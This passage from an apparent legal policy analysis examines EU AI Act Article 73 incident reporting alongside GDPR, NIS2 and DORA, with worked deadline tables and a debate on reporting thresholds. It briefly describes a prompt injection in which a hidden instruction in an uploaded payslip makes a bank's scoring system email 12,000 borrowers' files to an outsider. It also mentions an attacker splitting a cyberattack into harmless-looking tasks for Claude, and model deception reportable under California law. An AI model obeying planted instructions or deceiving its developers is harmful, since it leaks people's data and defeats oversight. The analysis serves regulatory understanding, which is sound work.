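DORA applies to banks, insurers and other financial companies, and it replaces the NIS2 reporting rules for them. It requires them to report only major incidents. Under the EU's detailed rules, a company must send a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. Neither the assistant's provider nor an ordinary employer has any duty under DORA.

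The medical-device regulations set almost the same time limits as Article 73, but they also require manufacturers to report near misses, meaning incidents that might have led to a death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. Their definition of a serious incident is narrower than Article 73's in that it excludes leaks of patient records that endanger nobody's health.

### When Article 73 gives way to another law

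Two paragraphs of Article 73 limit duplicate reports. Paragraph 9, in the text that the European Commission publishes, covers providers of Annex III systems who are subject to EU laws with reporting obligations "equivalent" to those of the AI Act. Under the AI Act, these providers report only incidents that fall under point (c) of the definition of a serious incident, which covers infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Paragraph 10 applies the same limit to AI systems that are medical devices or safety components of medical devices. It does not require the other reporting obligations to be equivalent, and providers report to an authority that each Member State chooses for this purpose.

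According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the company reports the underlying event under the sector's law and only the fundamental-rights aspect under the AI Act. Taylor Wessing (2025) reads the draft guidance the same way, and says that harm to health, for example, would be reported only to the sector's authority.

The Act does not define "equivalent". In its draft guidance, the European Commission treats NIS2, DORA and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a law on the physical protection of essential services, as equivalent because they cover the same sectors and require reports. It does not check whether those reports must cover the same harms.

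Other EU reporting laws often don't cover the same incidents as the AI Act. Suppose an AI system that controls pressure in a gas network misjudges a valve and a worker dies, but the gas supply continues. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires operators to report incidents that significantly disrupt an essential service or could do so, and NIS2 covers events that compromise data or services. A death without any disruption may meet neither test. If those laws count as equivalent to the AI Act's reporting rules, the provider does not have to report the death under Article 73 either, although death comes first on the Act's list of serious incidents. A labour inspectorate would probably hear of it, but the authority responsible for the AI system might not.

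A court could avoid this gap by holding that a law is equivalent only if it requires the same outcomes to be reported to a public authority in a similar time. But hardly any law would meet that test. Medical-device law comes closest, and it already has its own paragraph, so paragraph 9 would apply to almost nothing. Courts dislike interpretations that leave a provision with no effect, so the Commission's looser reading may survive.

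The draft is less convincing on who benefits from the exemption. Paragraph 9 requires the provider to be subject to the other law, but a software company that sells a control system to a grid operator is usually not a critical entity, even though its customer is. Yet the draft concludes that, because the other law covers the sector, only fundamental-rights violations remain reportable for infrastructure systems in Annex III. Under an earlier passage, however, if a provider learns that a customer has reported a severe disruption under NIS2, and the provider's AI system caused it, the provider should treat the disruption as a serious incident under the AI Act if it is irreversible. That passage fits the article better. As the article is worded, the exemption helps an operator that builds its own system, but an outside vendor still has to report all serious incidents.

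### Double report or gap when the data are personal

The meaning of "equivalent" hardly matters for a leak of personal data. If such a leak is a serious incident, it falls under point (c), the only category that must still be reported under paragraphs 9 and 10.

The European Commission does not list the GDPR among the equivalent laws, but says it will explain later how GDPR breach notices relate to Article 73 reports. Treating the GDPR as equivalent would also be odd, because nearly every company that sells AI systems for the uses in Annex III could then stop reporting deaths and serious property damage under the AI Act. Nearly all of these companies process some personal data and are therefore subject to the GDPR.

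The number of reports therefore depends on which of the two readings of Article 3(49) applies. On the broad reading, the employer reports the leak to the data protection authority under the GDPR and to the market surveillance authority under Article 26(5) of the AI Act, and the provider also reports it under Article 73. On the narrow reading, the only report is the employer's to the data protection authority, unless the leak leads to further harm.

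The data protection authority can investigate processors as well as controllers, but it may not realise that 50 other companies use the same product. Even if it does, Article 73 does not require it to alert the market surveillance authority, which, on the narrow reading, may therefore learn of the flaw only by chance.

Under the broad reading, a data leak does require two reports, but the employer sends the GDPR notice and the provider files the Article 73 report. The duplication that critics describe arises where one company is both, such as an employer that built its own hiring tool.

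### The timetable for the recruitment assistant

In this example, the employer notices the leak at 10:00 on Monday 6 March 2028 and telephones the provider at 09:00 on Tuesday. Under the EU's general regulation on time limits, the hour in which the event falls does not count. This would move each hourly deadline below to the end of the hour in which it falls, but it would be unwise to plan on using the extra time.

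| Deadline (March 2028) | Who | Duty | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7, 10:00 | Employer | AI Act, Article 26(5): tell the provider, then the authority (24 hours under the draft guidance) | **Depends on the reading.** Broad: yes. Narrow: no, without further harm |
| Tuesday 7, 10:00 | Employer | NIS2 early warning | Not for an ordinary office employer; probably for a hospital or other listed entity |
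| Wednesday 8, 09:00 | Provider | NIS2 early warning | Only if it is a cloud company of at least medium size |
| Wednesday 8, 09:00 | Provider | Cyber Resilience Act early warning | Probably not for a pure web service |
| Thursday 9, 10:00 | Employer | GDPR, Article 33: notify the data protection authority | Yes |
| Thursday 9, 10:00 | Employer | NIS2 notification | As for the early warning |
| Thursday 9 | Provider | AI Act, Article 73: two-day limit | **Depends on the reading**, and on whether the leak is a widespread infringement |
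| Friday 10, 09:00 | Provider | Notifications under NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act | As for the early warnings |
| No fixed date | Employer | GDPR, Article 34: tell the 12,000 applicants | Yes, almost certainly |
| No fixed date | Provider | GDPR, Article 33(2): tell the employer | Already satisfied here; applies again for each further customer with a leak |
| Tuesday 21 or Wednesday 22 | Provider | AI Act, Article 73: ordinary limit | **Depends on the reading** |

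The two AI Act dates for the provider are a day earlier if the period starts when the employer became aware. Any final report under NIS2 would be due a month after the notification, around 10 April.

In the first hours, before filling in any forms, the employer should stop the assistant from sending mail, save the mail log and find out which records leaked. It tells the provider on Tuesday morning and needs the provider's first explanation of the cause by Wednesday evening to include it in the GDPR notice.

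The reports may appear to describe different events. The employer's GDPR notice will give the number of people as 12,000, while the provider's report may give only the handful of recruiters who count as users on the draft form. That form also has a field for reports under other laws, which Freshfields expects to help authorities see how others are handling the same event. The provider should use this field to give the date of the employer's notice and the authority that received it.

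Under the GDPR, a company that processes data across several Member States deals mainly with one lead data protection authority, but under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider must report to the authorities of every Member State where the incident occurred. If the applicants live in Austria, Germany and Italy, the leak might require one GDPR notice and three AI Act reports.

### The same leak at a bank

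Suppose a bank has built its own system for scoring loan applicants, which is also a high-risk use. The system reads payslips that applicants upload, and a hidden instruction in one of them makes it email 12,000 borrowers' files to an outsider. The bank notices at 10:00 on Monday 6 March and classifies the incident as major at 15:00.

| Deadline (March 2028) | Duty of the bank | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
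| Monday 6, 19:00 | DORA initial notification | Yes, if the incident is major |
| Thursday 9, 10:00 | GDPR notice to the data protection authority | Yes |
| Thursday 9, 19:00 | DORA intermediate report, if the bank sent the first at 19:00 on Monday | Yes, if the incident is major |
| Tuesday 21 | AI Act, Article 73 | **Depends on the reading** |

Under DORA's detailed rules, an incident must affect critical services to be major. If it does, malicious, unauthorised access that may lead to data loss is enough. The bank could argue that the attacker never gained access, since he only submitted a payslip and the system did the rest. A supervisor would probably reject this argument, because the attacker obtained files he had no right to see. If the argument succeeded, the incident would have to cross at least two of DORA's other thresholds to be major, and 12,000 borrowers are well short of the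 100,000-client threshold.

The bank is subject to DORA, so in the Commission's view it benefits from Article 73(9). That spares it from filing an AI Act report on property damage caused by the scoring system, for example, but not on the leak. The banking association AFME's complaint to the Commission about duplicate reports is strongest in this case, because one company may have to write three sets of reports about one event. Under Article 74(6) of the AI Act, the bank's financial supervisor will normally also be the market surveillance authority for its scoring system, so two of the three may go to the same institution.

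If the bank bought the system instead, the vendor is the provider. DORA does not require such a vendor to report incidents to the supervisor, so on the wording of Article 73(9) it is not exempt. Under the AI Act, the vendor would therefore have to report a borrower's death after a wrongful refusal if the system caused the death. A bank that had built the same system would not have to report the death under the AI Act, and probably not under DORA either, because DORA is concerned with IT failures.

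### The second Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed two omnibus laws. The one on AI became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The other, on data, privacy and cybersecurity, is still a proposal. It would change where and when companies report a leak.

The Commission wants ENISA to run a single entry point through which a company could notify all the relevant authorities. Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act* lists the laws it would serve: the GDPR, NIS2, DORA, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive and the eIDAS Regulation on electronic identification. The AI Act is not on the list. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE asks the legislature to add it, along with the Cyber Resilience Act.

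The proposal would amend the GDPR so that a company must notify the authority only of breaches likely to cause a high risk to individuals, the threshold at which it must already tell the individuals themselves. It would also extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. The Council, which represents the Member States' governments, at first resisted the longer deadline. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note by its Presidency, explains that earlier drafts kept 72 hours because companies would report only grave breaches, and authorities need to hear quickly when highly sensitive data leaks. In June the Presidency switched to 96 hours because several governments wanted a more ambitious simplification.

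Governments expected to agree their position that month but took the item off the agenda after a group led by Germany asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council's text keeps the high-risk threshold and the 96-hour deadline but drops the EU-level entry point. Each Member State would set up its own national entry point for reports under different EU laws, supported by an EU information point. ENISA would also have to develop open-source software that Member States could use, according to the Presidency's note.

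Talks with the European Parliament cannot start until it has its own position. By October its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy alone, according to *Ranking* (2026) by noyb, a privacy campaign group. In March EU leaders had called for agreement on all pending simplification packages before the end of 2026, but by November Lewis Silkin gave their target as the end of 2027. Even if they meet the later target, companies may get time to adapt, so the 72-hour rule may well still apply when the assistant leaks data in March 2028.

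If the new rules applied by then, the employer would still have to report the theft of the 12,000 CVs, because it is a high-risk breach, but would have until 10:00 on Friday 10 March. The employer would probably no longer have to report the accidental leak of the ranked list. Unless the broad reading of Article 3(49) prevailed, authorities might then never learn that the assistant sends confidential lists to strangers unprompted.

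In June 2026 the EDPB adopted a common template for breach notices under the present law and opened it for comment until 5 August, according to Mondaq's *EDPB Adopts Common Data Breach Notification Template* (2026). The EDPB will then decide when national authorities must start using it.

### Should one report serve every law?

The main argument for merging reports is that, on the first day of a leak, the few people who know what happened are busy stopping it and also have to explain it to several authorities in several formats. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* describes the present arrangement as a compliance headache that adds to the stress of those first hours and days. In *Digital Omnibus package*, the law firm Bird & Bird expects the principle of "report once, share many" to lower costs while keeping oversight strong. Authorities should benefit too, since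 they would work from the same facts instead of accounts that different departments wrote on different days.

France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden argued against an EU portal in a joint paper in March 2026, the *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications*. They argue that national response teams help victims during attacks as well as collecting reports, and that companies talk to these teams because they have built up trust over years. They also say that most organisations operate in one or a few Member States and would gain little from a cross-border system. In their view, a single database of unrepaired weaknesses across 27 countries would also be an attractive target, and if it failed, reporting would fail everywhere at once.

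The Commission had answers to some of the objections to a single reporting portal. *EU Commission sets out details for single-entry cyber incident reporting platform* (Tar and Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission's plan preserved companies' direct ties with national regulators and gave Member States a formal role in design and oversight. A technical workshop in February concluded that a portal could accommodate different legal requirements and national systems, according to slides in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). ENISA's platform for the Cyber Resilience Act suggests that a common portal can be built, though it handles a narrower kind of report and has been running for less than three months. The security objection is harder to answer, because it gets stronger as more companies use the portal.

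The six governments and the industry disagree on where reports should go, but they agree that a single website does not help much if the laws behind it still set different requirements. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* says that the Commission's proposal would leave the thresholds, deadlines and addressees of NIS2 unchanged. The governments want to align deadlines, templates and definitions before centralising reporting, and DIGITALEUROPE warns that simplification cannot stop at the portal.

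A common form would help the bank a lot, because the bank must file every report itself. It would help less with the recruitment assistant, where the employer and the provider report at different times and know different things. A merged form could not be complete until they had pooled their knowledge. The two need a way to link their reports, such as a shared reference number, which would let the product's supervisor connect a dozen employers' breach notices to one hiring tool. The Commission's proposed entry point could not provide this link because it would leave out the AI Act.

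## Whether the reporting threshold is set in the right place

The Commission's draft would probably require the recruitment assistant's provider to report a leak of 12,000 records, but not a leak of 12 or a stray e-mail that a recruiter stopped in time. Some researchers want authorities to hear about the smaller events too. Others argue that Article 73 does not cover harm that several AI systems cause together or that builds up over many events. Banks and software companies want to confine the duty to grave cases because they fear that trivial reports would make the important ones harder to notice.

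### Near misses and lesser incidents

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from citizens. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) lists what a mandatory report should contain, including the severity of the harm, technical data and the people affected. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Dixon and Frase count near misses as incidents and want mandatory reports of all incidents, whatever their severity. CSET also recommends an independent agency to uncover facts that are not obvious when a company files its report.

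The main argument for a wider duty is that small events reveal patterns. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes harms that look insignificant one at a time but are severe in aggregate, and notes that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also include near misses in their working definition of an incident. The European Commission's draft lends some support to a wider duty. It names the early detection of "potentially harmful patterns" as an aim of Article 73, and authorities cannot detect a pattern early if they see it only after large-scale harm.

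Suppose a recruiter must confirm every reply before the assistant sends it, and recruiters catch nine in ten messages that contain someone else's data. On average, nine near misses will come before the first leak, and there is a 90% chance that at least one will. A provider that had to report near misses could usually warn the authority before any applicant was harmed.

That calculation depends on someone recognising and reporting each near miss. A busy recruiter may just delete the message, and there is no victim to complain. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Providers that rely on software alone would therefore miss many events, and probably a larger share of the harmless ones.

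The paper also concedes that a wider duty would burden companies and authorities, especially if officials have to review reports manually, and that collecting reports does not reduce risk by itself. Language models can now do much of the sorting, but companies would still have to investigate each event, which would account for most of the cost.

### Harm from several systems or many small events

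*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the draft guidance assumes a single system and a single event behind each incident. It points to pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, which pushed prices up by reacting to each other without any agreement between the owners. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems reacted to one another and wiped out nearly a trillion dollars of market value within minutes. In a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attacker split the operation into harmless-looking tasks for Claude. The paper recommends that the guidance cover interactions between systems and cumulative harm, and give users, researchers and whistleblowers a way to report incidents.

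Most of these examples fall outside Article 73 because they did not involve high-risk AI systems. Setting petrol prices and trading shares are not high-risk uses under Annex III, and no provider had put Claude, the general-purpose model the attacker used, on the market for a high-risk purpose. New guidance on causation would not make any of these events reportable. The legislature would have to add a high-risk use or create a separate reporting duty.

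Their example of false data fed into networked AI systems that control a power grid fits Article 73 much better, since safety components in electricity supply are high-risk. The draft's causation test also handles shared causes better than they suggest, because both malfunctions count if the harm needed both.

The test fails when either of two malfunctions would have been enough to cause the harm on its own. Suppose two AI systems each open a valve too far, and one open valve would have been enough to flood the pumping station. Preventing either malfunction alone would not have prevented the flood, so neither system is a cause under a literal reading of the test. The Commission could fix this by adding one sentence stating that a system is also a cause if it contributed materially to the harm.

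*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists whether a recurring failure is one incident or many as an unanswered question. The answer affects whether harm that accumulates over many events gets reported. Instead of using one instruction to extract 12,000 records, an attacker could submit 12,000 applications that each extract one. The applicants would be no better off, but a provider that treated each e-mail as a separate incident would never reach the draft's "large scale". For Article 73, it would be sensible to add up events that have the same cause in the same product, even if they happen at different employers. Nothing in Article 3(49) prevents that, and counting each event separately would let an attacker stay below the threshold by extracting records one at a time.

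Rules of this kind do not help when the events involve products from different companies. An employer might sort CVs with one provider's tool and score interviews with another's. If each tool passes 50% of younger applicants and 43% of older ones, older applicants pass each stage at 0.86 times the rate of younger ones. If the two results are also independent, 25% of younger applicants pass both stages but only 18.5% of older ones, and the ratio falls to 0.74. EU law sets no fixed limit, but US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Each tool's own ratio is above 0.8, so each provider could look at its own figures and see no incident.

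Only the employer could notice, because it alone has both sets of figures. Article 26(5) requires it to report serious incidents, but not to combine the results of separate systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in every jurisdiction it covered. Each reporting duty in the sample requires one organisation to report on what it controls, and no public body is responsible for combining the reports.

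The criticism about outsiders is only partly fair, because Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. A researcher who notices a pattern across several hiring tools can file such a complaint, but she would have to allege an infringement and would not see any company's logs.

### The case for a high threshold

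BSA, the software industry association, supports early warning but wants reports limited to events that materially affect health or safety, disrupt critical infrastructure or seriously infringe fundamental rights. It opposes including routine glitches. These criteria are close to the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49), so BSA mostly disagrees with proposals to go further.

The banks' association AFME objects to details that add work during an incident. It asked why a deployer has only 24 hours to act when a provider has up to 15 days, and suggested that a deployer should not have to report if the provider does. The deadlines differ because the deployer only has to pass on what it saw, while the provider has to find a cause. Dropping the deployer's report would make it easier for a provider to leave an incident unreported.

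AFME is more persuasive on the ban on altering a system before telling the authorities. Responding to an incident normally involves updates and changes to settings, so the association wants the ban to cover only changes that may "significantly" affect the investigation. It also proposed adding a field to the form for the GDPR notice's reference number, which would link the two companies' reports with almost no extra work.

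There is little evidence on the cost of reporting. Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry* gives the industry association's estimate that the AI Act could cost companies about €3.3 billion a year. That figure covers the whole Act, so it cannot be used to estimate what a lower reporting threshold would add. Providers also bear much of the cost of detecting incidents anyway, because they must monitor their systems after sale.

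ZVEI (2025), which represents Germany's electrical and digital companies, also questioned whether the country could staff its authorities in time. It was arguing for a later start, which the Omnibus has since provided, not for fewer incident reports. A staff shortage could justify requiring either fewer reports or more. An authority with five inspectors would struggle to read 10,000 reports, but it also couldn't visit many companies, so it would depend more on their reports.

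### What older reporting duties produced

The GDPR has the lowest threshold of the large EU reporting duties. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) reports an average of 443 breach notices a day in the year to 27 January 2026, up 22% from 363. That is about 162,000 a year across the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom. The total is approximate because some countries publish no figures and the law firm extrapolated from part-year data for many others.

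The number of notices does not show whether authorities learned anything from them. The best evidence on that is that the authorities have asked for fewer notices. In February 2026 the EU's data protection bodies supported raising the threshold to high-risk breaches, and argued that this would significantly cut companies' work without weakening the protection of personal data (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). DLA Piper describes the authorities as "inundated".

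Evidence from GDPR breach reporting is industry's strongest support for its case against a low threshold, though it applies only partly to Article 73. Almost every organisation in Europe holds personal data, while only providers of high-risk systems file Article 73 reports, so even a low threshold would produce far fewer reports than the GDPR does. The GDPR also requires companies to record every breach, including those they don't report, and an authority can ask to see the record. The AI Act has no explicit register of near misses. A provider's monitoring after sale should capture them, but Article 72 leaves much of the detail to the provider's own plan.

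A low threshold does not guarantee that companies report every incident that meets it. When the daily average of GDPR breach notifications rose only from 335 to 363, DLA Piper (2025) suggested that organisations had become wary of reporting because it might lead to investigations, fines and compensation claims. The sharp rise a year later does not fit that explanation well. The firm now says the reason is unclear, but mentions cyberattacks and new reporting laws as possible causes.

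Reporting of medical device problems has a longer history. In 1986 Congress's auditor, the US General Accounting Office, found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and that serious problems were less likely to be reported than minor ones. The United States later extended the reporting duty to hospitals. US manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would probably cause death or serious injury if they happened again, so the duty covers near misses. The FDA now receives more than two million reports a year. It uses them to spot possible faults, but warns that they can be incomplete, late or unverified and cannot show how often a fault occurs. The 1986 figure is old and American, so it is weak evidence of how well European manufacturers report today.

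Before NIS2 replaced them, EU telecom rules required operators to report significant security incidents to national authorities, which sent yearly summaries to ENISA. ENISA counted 170 incidents for 2020 and 168 for 2021. The summaries normally included only outages above a certain size and length, but because the reports used common categories, ENISA could show that system failures caused roughly six in ten. A few hundred comparable reports gave a clearer picture of causes than a much larger number of inconsistent ones could have. However, they contained almost no information about smaller faults and very little about leaks, since nearly all of them concerned lost service.

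None of these duties shows that authorities prevented harm by receiving individual reports of minor events, but they do suggest that common categories and follow-up matter more than the number of reports. Article 88 of the EU Medical Device Regulation contains a compromise that suits this evidence. It requires a manufacturer to report a statistically significant increase in non-serious incidents over the rate it stated in its technical documentation.

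The same rule would be easy to apply to the recruitment assistant. Suppose the provider's file predicts that recruiters will block two misaddressed messages a month across all employers. If such messages occur independently and at a steady rate, six or more in a month would happen by chance only about 1.7% of the time. Six blocked messages in February 2028, just after version 1.1 came out, would therefore oblige the provider to send a single report. A provider could avoid this by predicting a high rate, but that would put an embarrassing number in its own file, where an authority could compare it with the test reports.

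### How other jurisdictions define a reportable incident

Schwab and colleagues examined rules that apply to general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, and found that ten have no duty of their own to report serious incidents. France and Germany rely on EU law, and the other eight are Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Outside the EU, no binding reporting duty currently applies to any provider. Of the 27 reporting provisions they found, 19 set no consequence for failing to report. None of the 20 jurisdictions has a binding duty to report near misses.

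The mapping is a working paper and leaves out the United States and China. It also focuses on duties that serious incidents trigger, so it may omit general laws that cover some AI failures without mentioning AI. The table adds California's law, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Events without harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | One of the four outcomes in Article 3(49) | 2, 10 or 15 days | No |
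| California, Senate Bill 53 | Developers of the most capable models | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Only deception |
| South Korea, financial guidelines (voluntary) | Financial companies | An AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk, or a concern that one may occur | Immediately | Yes |
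| Brazil, rules for the courts | Public bodies | Adverse events involving generative AI | 72 hours | Unclear |

California's definition of a reportable incident is narrower than the EU's on leaks. Developers there must report the theft of a model's weights only if it causes death or bodily injury, whereas the EU's Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report the theft itself. New York has adopted California's definition. But California also requires developers to report when a model deceives them and so raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been harmed, and Article 73 has no similar requirement.

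To ease companies' fear of reporting, India's AI guidelines propose a national incident database to which companies could report without threat of penalty. An Indian committee on AI in finance also recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to encourage early disclosure. A European duty to report near misses would probably need some protection of this kind, because a provider that reports a blocked e-mail today gives the authority a reason to look at its technical file and may be fined.

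### Findings that would change the argument

Better evidence on the threshold may arrive before the first Article 73 report, because the Cyber Resilience Act already requires reports of exploited flaws even where no serious harm followed. If the authorities publish what share of those reports led to a fix or a warning before other customers were harmed, a high share would weaken BSA's prediction that more reports make serious cases harder to spot. A low share should make Dixon and Frase doubt that reports of near misses would do better, since the Cyber Resilience Act reports already have a short deadline and a common platform.

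The proposed change to the GDPR would test the effect of raising a reporting threshold. Once companies report only high-risk breaches, authorities could inspect a sample of the internal records and count the breaches that companies had wrongly treated as minor. If they found very few, the case for a high threshold under Article 73 would be much stronger.

AFME's claim that other laws already catch everything except infringements of fundamental rights is the easiest to test. A single documented case in which a bank's scoring system seriously harmed someone's health without an IT failure or a data breach would count against it.

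For Fernández Ashman and colleagues, the decisive evidence would be an investigation showing that two high-risk systems together caused serious harm and that each provider had reasonably concluded it did not have to report. Their examples so far mostly fall outside the high-risk rules. Authorities can find such a case only by comparing logs from several providers, and the Act currently assigns no authority to do that routinely.
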